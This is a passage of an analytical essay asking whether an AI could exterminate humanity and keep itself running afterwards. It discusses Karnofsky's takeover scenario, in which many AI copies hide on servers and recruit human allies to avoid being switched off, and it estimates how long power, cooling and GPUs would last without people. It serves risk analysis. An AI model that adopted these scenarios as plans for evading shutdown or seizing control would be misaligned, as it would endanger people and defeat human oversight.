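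Deutsch's argument therefore applies more strongly to running a civilisation after people are gone than to killing them. A civilisation of machines would keep meeting problems that it had to explain before it could solve them, and nobody creative would be left to explain them. Killing everyone is a task that can be finished, and a system that had finished it would need no further new explanations for that purpose.

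### Systems that imitate people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make a different argument for the safety of some AI systems, which is easily confused with an argument about invention. They consider an advanced algorithm trained to behave as a human would. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training that makes an AI harder to tell apart from people should push it away from such behaviour.

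Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some process inside the imitator taking control of it to pursue its own goals. They find each one implausible. Their reassurance does not cover agents that plan over long periods and are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Developers train these agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible, and Cohen and Hutter think regulators should restrict such agents.

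One commenter beneath the post accepted the conclusion but objected to the reasoning. The commenter argued that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has been able to, so history is little guide to what people would do with that much power. An imitator that is safe only because it is weak may stop being safe when it becomes stronger. Another commenter replied that most people would not try to acquire such power. Someone with $10 million, for instance, would have little reason to take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The first commenter doubted this and expected that well over 1% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could.

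The objection damages the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument, about control, more than the second. People may want power, but few want everyone dead, since nobody would be left to admire them. That is a claim about motives, not ability. People invent things, so a good enough imitation of an inventor would too. Cohen and Hutter's imitator might be harmless despite being inventive, so their argument does not support the idea that a system is harmless *because* it cannot invent.

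It is also unclear how many real systems the argument covers. Developers first train today's leading language models to predict human writing, then train them further by reinforcement learning. The first stage resembles imitation, but the second is closer to what Cohen and Hutter warn about. Running a hundred million exact imitations of one person at once is also different from running one, and no human has ever existed in multiple copies.

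### A very large number of ordinary minds

Many accounts of AI takeover involve a superintelligence that invents weapons beyond human understanding. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them.

He supposes that around 2036 somebody develops an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculates that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each on the hardware that trained it. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and around 5–10% of the world's working-age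 population. The copies could then earn money, buy more hardware and grow in number to billions.

Karnofsky leaves aside why the AIs would attack and assumes that they all cooperate. They would first need somewhere safe to run, because people could try to switch them off. He thinks they could get this by recruiting human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's own servers. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

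Karnofsky's argument doesn't require superhuman inventiveness, but it does assume ordinary human inventiveness. He gives the AIs "human-like research and planning abilities", and he expects them to find more efficient ways of using their hardware and to develop weapons. Near the end, he says he is frightened by something that can make plans and develop "its own technology" while outnumbering people. He therefore shows that a system might not have to be *more* inventive than people, which is a weaker claim than the third premise.

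Much of his argument holds without the research. AIs that could not invent anything could still earn money from ordinary jobs, recruit people, break into computers by known methods and take over machines that people had built. He suggests that AIs might already be operating many drones and other military equipment by then. Conquerors have often won with weapons that both sides already had, so numbers and coordination might be enough for a takeover.

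A hundred million uninventive AIs might not be enough for extinction. By "defeat" Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and the last two do not require them to reach every survivor. The AIs would still have only the existing means of killing, though they would be much better placed to use them and to build ones that people had designed but never built. They could also search for survivors in far more places at once.

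### What AI systems can now invent

Much of the dispute assumes that AI systems can only apply what people already know. In mathematics, at least, that is no longer true.

In October 2025 OpenAI's vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main database of Erdős problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Ten months later, OpenAI published ten results from its model GPT-6 Astra, and Bloom called them "big news". OpenAI argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it would be a misrepresentation to claim human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI.

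Companies can choose which successes to publish, so a test with a fixed set of problems is more informative. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their importance and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

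GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and its total rose to five. Reaching five took more than $220,000 of computing, and another 172 attempts at most of the other problems produced no solutions. A low score may partly reflect the work of formalising an argument, since writing a proof in Lean is itself a large task. An earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

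The numbers changed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the results, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

That release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results, all from a model that OpenAI had not made public. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two.

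Most of the work remains unverified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the rest will contain possibly serious errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, and that just one had a proof in Lean.

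Even a correct proof of an open conjecture may come from searching a defined space. In Epoch's test, a person chose each problem, a formal statement defined what would count as an answer, and a computer could check any answer immediately. Finding the proof might still take a new idea, but the model did not have to decide what was worth proving. In OpenAI's release, the model may have posed some of the questions itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected this because some questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

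OpenAI's most prominent claim since then shows how hard it is to distinguish invention from very thorough use of earlier work. On 26 October, it announced that a model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. This is the first part of a famous problem whose second part, the "mass gap", remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", they would have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off.

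Five physicists reviewed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement dated 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish what the company had announced. The submission passed the stronger tests they devised, but they add that it does not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. The mathematician Peter Woit is much more critical. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, and in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he sees little sign of the new ideas the subject needs.

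If Witten is right about the ten Balabans, the proof also supports part of Karnofsky's argument, that a lot of ordinary effort can substitute for a new idea when somebody has already laid out a programme of work. It supports him less when nobody has, as would be the case for a means of killing that nobody has thought of.

The evidence from research on AI itself is more mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's findings from testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR judged the model a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results can be verified. Doing well on these tasks is better evidence of skill at searching than of open-ended innovation, because they come with a test of success. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development at Anthropic, but thought this unlikely.

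Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for a machine, because a model can test a proof in Lean at any time without building anything. Someone designing a physical device has to build and test it, which takes materials, time and often other people. Hughes and colleagues say that an open-ended system must refine its ideas "in interaction with a source of evidence", and in most sciences that evidence comes from slow experiments. A model that can settle an Erdős problem is clearly inventive in some sense, but it might still be unable to invent a machine.

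This evidence means that the most advanced AI systems can no longer be assumed incapable of discovery. The claim that an AI incapable of discovery cannot threaten humanity may therefore not apply to them, even if it is true. To reassure anyone about these systems, the claim would have to be that an AI incapable of open-ended innovation cannot threaten humanity, since nobody has shown that they can innovate in this way. But a limited ability to search might already be enough to find a missing means of killing.

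### Known and novel weapons in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic already distinguishes between known and newly invented means in deciding which safeguards its models need. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has two separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains them:

- A model reaches **CB-1** if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a *known* weapon.
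- A model reaches **CB-2** if it could in effect replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing *novel* weapons.

CB-1 does not require the model to invent anything, yet Anthropic still considers it serious enough to restrict what the public can do. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security reports that in version 5.2 these safeguards block most biology research tasks. Organisations must apply and pass vetting to use Mythos for such work.

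CB-2 measures whether a model can do the work of a rare expert. Such experts might spend their time developing something whose principle is already known, so the threshold could cover both means that nobody has thought of and means that nobody has managed to build. It therefore does not exactly match the last row of the table above. Neither threshold is about extinction, since a novel weapon could kill far fewer people than an existing one. Both concern what a model adds to a person's abilities rather than what it could do alone.

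On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Mowshowitz, it judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the CB-2 threshold among the changes to the policy.

Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scientific tasks, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without Mythos 5.2. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

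Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overrated the originality of small variations on existing work. That is a serious weakness for open-ended innovation, where the system must judge for itself whether a new idea is good. It matters much less when a model helps someone apply a method that already works.

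Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. He expects a later model to improve suddenly when somebody finds a way around these failures of judgement, and he is not convinced that the current tests would catch it in advance.

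## What AI systems need to keep running without people

The AI in the earlier example, which took six years to kill the last survivors, would have to keep its electricity, cooling and processors working throughout. In the essay that set out her milestone, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares this upkeep to the way our bodies constantly fight decay. Depending on which work lapsed, a data centre could stop within about a day or keep running for years.

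### Electricity

Electricity would probably fail first. A grid has to generate almost exactly as much power as its customers use at every moment. Automatic controls correct small mismatches within seconds, while people in control rooms schedule the power stations, route power around broken lines and send out repair crews. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into untrimmed trees, and a software fault disabled the control room's alarms. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

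If everyone died, fuel deliveries would stop, demand would change in ways no operator had planned for, and faults would go unrepaired. Nobody has tested how long a modern grid would last unattended, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on how each kind of plant works.

| Power source | What would stop it | Rough time unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Falling pipeline pressure, with little fuel stored on site | Hours to days |
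| Coal | Nobody to move coal from the stockpile towards the boiler | About a day |
| Nuclear | Automatic shutdown after a fault or the loss of the grid | Days to weeks, despite fuel for 18 to 24 months |
| Hydroelectric | Blocked intakes and tripped safety switches | Weeks to months, perhaps longer |
| Wind | Faults that need a technician | Weeks to a few years, turbine by turbine |
| Solar | Failed inverters, dirt and storm damage | Years, with falling output |

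The longest-lasting sources of electricity mostly depend on others that fail much earlier. Solar panels need inverters to convert their output into the kind of current the grid carries, and most inverters switch off when they lose the grid's signal, so a country could be full of working panels and have no electricity. Restarting a dead grid is also slow, because crews have to start a few stations that need no outside power and then reconnect the rest piece by piece.

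If the grid failed, a data centre's batteries would typically power it for the minutes its diesel generators take to start, and the generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. An AI system that relied on the public grid would therefore be unlikely to last a month without people, however many spare processors it had.

A data centre next to a solar farm could have power for much longer if its inverters can work without a grid and its batteries can carry it through the night. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), which models the power supply of such sites over 25 years, puts the typical life of a battery system at 15 years. It adds that an operator could in theory install enough extra batteries at the start to have sufficient capacity left after 25. These estimates assume regular maintenance, such as washing the compressors of gas turbines, so they are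 closer to an upper limit for an abandoned site. They still suggest that a site built for the purpose could have power for years, compared with days for an ordinary one.

### Cooling and networks

A modern AI processor gives off 700 watts or more of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. If the cooling stopped, the processors would slow down and then shut down within minutes. Pumps and chillers already run automatically, but people clean filters, treat the water, find leaks and replace worn pumps.

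With that care, the equipment lasts a long time. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) assumes a 20-year life for the cooling system of the French supercomputer Jean Zay and 25 years for its power supply equipment. An unattended cooling system would probably last months to a few years, depending on how many spare pumps it could switch to and how hard the processors were working. Cooling that relies on a town's water supply would stop when the town's pumps stopped.

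Failure records can understate how important cooling is. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a training job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. It attributes only two of them to cooling, but the building had maintenance staff, so the count doesn't show how often cooling would fail without them.

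Network switches and cables caused another 36. A system confined to one building could do without the public internet, which would fail with the grid, and it might not need much of the building. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran LLaMA-70B, a model far weaker than today's best, on sixteen old second-hand GPUs. However, a system still pursuing survivors would need to communicate with its robots over long distances.

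### How fast processors fail

Suppose that a fixed fraction *f* of the working processors fails each year and nobody replaces them. If there are *N*<sub>0</sub> at the start, the number still working after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup>

With *f* at 9%, the fraction left after ten years is 0.91<sup>10</sup>, or about 39%. Half would have failed after a little more than seven years.

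The 9% comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, the training stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta blamed 148 of these interruptions on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory. If each of these 220 interruptions was caused by a different GPU that had permanently failed, 1.3% of the GPUs failed in 54 days, or 9% a year. Meta's table lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1% of interruptions, though 148 is 35% of 419. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the annual rate is about 8%.

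This calculation is weak because it assumes that each interruption was a dead processor. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes faults that need a reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can resume on the same hardware. At ByteDance, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs, and in a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting could resolve 73% of failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's monitoring software detected more than 44,000 failures among 9,600 GPUs in three months, or over four per GPU, yet training continued 97% of the time.

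Meta's later job gives a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Each server has eight GPUs, so this is about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 30% of them, which makes *f* about 3%. Including faults in devices attached to the servers' internal connections, some of which were GPUs, raises *f* to 5%. These estimates may still be too high, because one bad machine can cause several interruptions. The team traced 37 cases of corrupted numbers to seven servers.

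Both jobs were too short to show how processors age. The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) analyses more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned version of the data, in which 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs had at least one of two serious kinds of failure. Dividing the failures by the years of operation gives a failure rate of roughly 4% a year.

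*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a failure rate of 30% a year from an average lifetime of 2.8 years for Titan's GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-years of operation would have produced about 30,000 failures, seven times as many as the cleaned data contain. The 2.8 years may be the average age at failure of the GPUs that failed, leaving out those that never did.

No single failure rate describes Titan well. Its engineers had to rework the machine three times, and the replacement GPUs they installed in 2017 lasted much longer than the originals. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses only the older batch, because mixing the two would have biased the results. GPUs at the top of a cabinet also failed sooner than those at the bottom because of how air cooled them. An abandoned data centre whose cooling was getting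 worse would therefore lose processors faster every year.

The cluster that Cao and colleagues built from used parts had a GPU failure rate at the low end of the range. They tested the parts first, rejected the weak ones and ran 128 GPUs for a year. One GPU failed, a rate of 0.8%, although with so few GPUs the true rate could easily be 4%.

| Annual failure rate | Working after 6 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Closest data |
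|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 90% | 82% | Cao and colleagues |
| 4% | 78% | 66% | 44% | Salpekar and colleagues; *SSH-Net* |
| 9% | 57% | 39% | 15% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 30% | 12% | 3% | Under 0.1% | *GATE* |

Whole servers fail more often than their processors, and a GPU in a failed server can't be used until somebody moves it to a working one. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM encountered hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its AI systems, and many of the faults needed repair by the vendor. At that rate, 22–46% of the hardware would be out of action after a year without repairs.

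The formula also assumes that old processors fail no faster than new ones, which is unlikely over decades. Hard drives clearly wear out. In the model that *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) fits to records from the storage company Backblaze, the rate of wear-out failures rises almost in proportion to a drive's age. Its estimates for 2026 imply that wear would destroy about 6% of drives in four years, 29% in ten and 73% in twenty, though twenty years is longer than the records cover. If processors age in a similar way, the last column of the table is too optimistic.

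### Why estimates run from one year to decades

AI Impacts estimated that a GPU lasts about five to seven years and treated this as a deadline for any AI that had killed the people who make GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported a much shorter estimate, one to three years under heavy use, from a self-described Alphabet architect whose identity the site could not verify. Others expect processors to last for decades. These estimates can all be reasonable because they measure different things.

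A processor's *economic life* is how long it is profitable to keep. Companies replace working GPUs when newer ones do more for the same electricity, so estimates of economic life don't predict when the chips will stop working. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) describes a dispute over how long economic life is. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their equipment over four to six years, while the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three is realistic. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers and Meta lengthened its own.

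*Physical life* can be much longer. A V100, the kind of GPU that Cao and colleagues used, cost $10,000 when it came out in 2018. By March 2026 it sold second-hand for about $60 but could still run a language model. GPUs at Jean Zay spend five or six years in intensive use and then several more on lighter work. An AI that had no competitors and didn't pay for electricity would have no reason to scrap a slow processor that still worked.

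An AI could also make its processors last longer by using them less. The unverified Alphabet source recommended this too, but noted that cloud companies want their GPUs busy because idle ones earn nothing. An AI that could wait might run a few processors at low power and keep the rest switched off. It would think more slowly or run fewer copies, which might be a serious handicap while people were fighting back but a minor one afterwards.

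Estimates of decades may also describe how long the last processor in a large stock would last, rather than a typical one. If a site starts with 100,000 processors and loses 9% a year, about 1,000 will still be working after 49 years. Ageing would shorten that time, perhaps by a lot. But a system that needs only a few hundred of the 100,000 processors could run for far longer than five to seven years, as long as it has electricity and something to do the repairs.

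### Repair by machines with hands

Software already does much of the work of keeping a large cluster running. In the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because automated tools handled the other interruptions. People still repair the broken machines, though. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI processors whose software recovered from most failures unaided, but most repairs had to wait for outside companies.

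AI systems could take over more of the diagnosis, which sometimes took engineers at Meta several days. But to replace a part, a technician has to open the server, unplug cables without damaging nearby ones, and seat a new board with the right force. Without people or a machine that could do this, physical repairs would stop on the first day, and a data centre would run until it had used up its spare capacity.

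Cotra and Lee spent much of their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk on robots. Cotra pointed out that companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she used 10,000 a year as a working figure. They agreed that these robots were not yet very useful but disagreed about why.

Lee thought robots' bodies were inadequate, especially their hands. He said dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is a matter of physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have little data to learn from. She added that others expect different sensors to make up for this, as lidar and radar make up for a self-driving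 car's poorer vision.

Cotra suspected that robots' brains were the bigger problem, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful without better hands. She wanted to know whether anybody could build an excellent hand for $100 million, and whether good hands are missing because nobody knows how to make them or because making them isn't profitable yet.

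Lee also objected that robots need too much upkeep. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body, with the right inputs, works for 10 to 30 years. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be uneconomic for a company. It would be a bigger problem for an AI with no people, because other robots would have to do the repairs.

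The number of robots working at any time is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts, so durability limits the size of the workforce as much as production does. Factories making 10 million robots a year could sustain a workforce of 50 million if each lasted five years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week and nothing could repair it.

Maintaining a single data centre would be far easier than maintaining an economy, because the parts are standard and people could design the racks for clumsy robots. Lee himself said that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. Rebuilding them all would take decades, but a company might be able to redesign one building for robots in a year or two. Robots may therefore be able to keep AI systems running for several years well before they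 can make them self-sufficient.

### Spare parts

Robots that replace parts would need a supply of spares. Operators already keep some spare capacity. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of GPU errors and projected that a large system would need 5–20% more GPUs than its work required. But that allowance covers the time a machine is out of service before somebody repairs it, so it would not last long if nobody made repairs.

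The decay formula implies that a site that starts with *N*<sub>0</sub> processors and needs *K* of them can run for ln(*N*<sub>0</sub>/*K*) / −ln(1 − *f*) years. If 9% fail each year, a site with 20% more than it needs would run short in just under two years. With twice as many as it needs, it would last about seven years, which is enough for the six-year pursuit of survivors, and with ten times as many it would last about 24 years. Spares that are kept switched off might fail more slowly and extend these times.

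However, the site will stop when it runs out of *any* essential part. Eight components failed permanently in the cluster that Cao and colleagues built. Five were CPUs, two were network cards and one was a GPU, so spare GPUs would have replaced only one of the eight. A planner preparing for years without people would need the right mixture of pumps, fans, power supplies, seals, coolant and robot parts. The planner would also have to estimate how fast each wears out, although nobody has ever left them unattended in such a building for that long.

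An AI could also take parts from other sites, which would give it a much larger supply. It is harder to say whether it could rebuild an industry from what people left behind.

### Making new chips

Chip factories would be among the first things to stop. They need constant power, extremely pure water and a steady supply of special gases, and even a few minutes without power can ruin the wafers in production. But a data centre can go years without new chips, until its old ones wear out.

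The most advanced factories already move wafers between machines largely automatically, using carriers on ceiling tracks and software that schedules the work. Lee guessed that machines already do most of the routine tasks. People mainly maintain the equipment, adjust it and work out why a batch has gone wrong. An AI would have to learn to do this work, because even a highly automated factory can depend on it completely.

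A leading-edge chip goes through more than a thousand operations over roughly three months, and the factory relies on equipment and materials from many countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. AI Impacts notes that each stage of the supply chain has only a few important firms, located far apart. To make a replacement chip, AI systems would have to run these firms, their suppliers, and the ships and power stations that serve them.

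Collier asked Cotra how anybody could separate the industry that supports AI from the rest of the economy, since automating a chip factory might be very profitable while automating production of an obscure component several steps upstream might interest nobody. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would probably do most of this work. People automated arithmetic and chess separately, she said, but models became able to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, when companies trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

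Suppose that 1,000 jobs are essential to making chips and that engineers have a 99% chance of automating each one. If the jobs are independent, the chance of automating all 1,000 is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. Cotra in effect denies that the jobs are independent. A robot able to learn one unfamiliar job could probably learn most of the others, so the chance of automating all of them might not be much lower than the chance of automating the hardest one.

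### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. Lee thought it quite possible that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and workers in other industries have similar knowledge.

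This knowledge would be lost as soon as the people who have it died, whereas batteries and pumps wear out gradually. The loss would do no harm until something went wrong that only those people could fix. Dexterous robotic hands would not replace the knowledge. As AI Impacts points out, nearly everyone has hands that could do the work, but most people could not do it without a long apprenticeship.

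Cotra gave two replies. The first was that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge before then, because automating the Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. The second was that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can manage without it. They would read the textbooks for an unfamiliar job, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first reply is strongest for industries where expansion would be profitable, such as chipmaking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't meet demand, and Cotra expected strong pressure to build more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but doubted that human labour was the obstacle to building them. If the obstacle is expertise that is hard to write down, that expertise may be as hard to transfer to a machine as to an American factory. Cotra thought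 that profit would give companies a reason to try anyway, and Lee accepted that.

The second reply is more general, but learning by trial and error takes time and ruins material. Lee thought people restarting the industry might need decades even with the same textbooks. AI systems could do it sooner if they learned faster and shared every lesson among all their copies. But they would have to succeed before their existing processors ran out, which might take anywhere from a few years to a few decades by the estimates above.

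### How many people AI needs now

Nobody has counted the people whose work keeps AI running. In the debate, Cotra guessed that tens of millions are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of work, recording which tasks people do and which machines do.

The number of people needed could fall as robots take over more of the work. Cotra suggested that a future population of AIs with millions of robots might need only a few thousand people to do the remaining jobs. Lee thought that was far too low. He estimated that an AI-directed society would need tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered across the world and one group of people could not reach them all. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robot can't. The same goes for every telephone pole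 and crawl space.

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expresses this dependence as the fall in output if people stopped working. In every major sector it is still 100%. Farms have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everybody would starve. She proposes three milestones for each sector:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something, however little, without people.
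- **Parity:** removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would *increase* output, as it already does in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down.

She applies these to AI research and to "AI production", which includes the chips, factories and power stations. Adequacy in AI production is close to her idea of a barely self-sufficient population. It is hard to observe, because no company would hand its work over to machines that could only just manage it. Machines might therefore be able to run the chip industry alone for some time before anyone saw a sign of it.

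### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast mostly on his experience reporting on robots. Around 2020 he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere, though he could think of no major technical breakthrough they needed. Waymo's self-driving cars were handling 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, and the remaining cases took years. Now that the cars work, building and licensing enough of them will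 take more years.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. Cotra asked whether they should simply extrapolate if production doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, annual doubling would produce about 10 million in total after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13 and a billion after about 17, which is consistent with Lee's estimate. They disagree mainly about whether that period has begun, since Lee does not count today's robots as the prototype, and about how many robots would be enough.

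Cotra also expects AI to speed up progress. On Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI systems might be adequate at AI research within a couple of years, reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. After that, she thinks, adequacy in production would "mainly be a matter of" deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Lee's examples all concern that last stage, because in each one the technology worked, or very nearly worked, long before it was common.

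AI systems might also be able to keep running without robots. Cotra can imagine highly intelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, and she thinks it is hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agreed that smart enough AI would probably work something out, but said it might take decades to develop. This route would depend on invention, so it doesn't support the idea that an AI that can't innovate could become self-sufficient.

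Lee's record of delays is good evidence against assuming that working robots soon become common. It is weaker evidence about the AI industry, which has more money and a stronger motive than a company delivering lunches on thin margins. But AI systems would be self-sufficient only once every essential job could be done without people, including the one that takes longest to automate. Ten years therefore looks optimistic, even if most of the work is automated by then.

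They largely agreed on what would change their minds. Cotra would watch the quality of robotic hands, the number of humanoid robots produced and how much of the work machines have taken over at places like TSMC. Lee would watch, above all, how much humanoids cost and how easily they can be repaired. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person to carry the parts or fix the robot when it breaks. If that continues, output could grow enormously and still depend on people.

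## Whether AI systems could rebuild from what people left behind

Cotra and Lee forecast when AI systems could do every job their survival depends on. An AI that killed everyone before then would still have the world's computers, solar panels, vehicles and warehouses. It might live by *salvage*, running on what people had left behind while it learned to manufacture its own chips, panels and machines.

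If salvage works, an AI could outlive people even if they were still doing most of the world's physical work when they died. Under Cotra's definition, that AI would already be self-sufficient, because it could go on copying itself indefinitely. Self-sufficiency would then require a few capable robots and enough time, rather than a fully automated economy.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

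Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, defends the possibility that AI systems could rebuild from what people left behind in the comments on his post *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). When a commenter claimed that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months of its collapse, Byrnes asked what exactly would break.

He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as able as John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and operates two robots remotely. The AI can run another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and can do more physical work whenever they build another robot from scavenged parts.

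Byrnes points out that solar cells can work for 30 years and says that GPUs reportedly last for decades. Because the AI could not replace its chips, it would keep them clean and much cooler than their makers require. He expects it to find decent GPUs in ordinary houses and thinks large data centres hold hundreds of millions more. Learning to run a chip industry would take a long time, but he sees no reason the AI would have to hurry.

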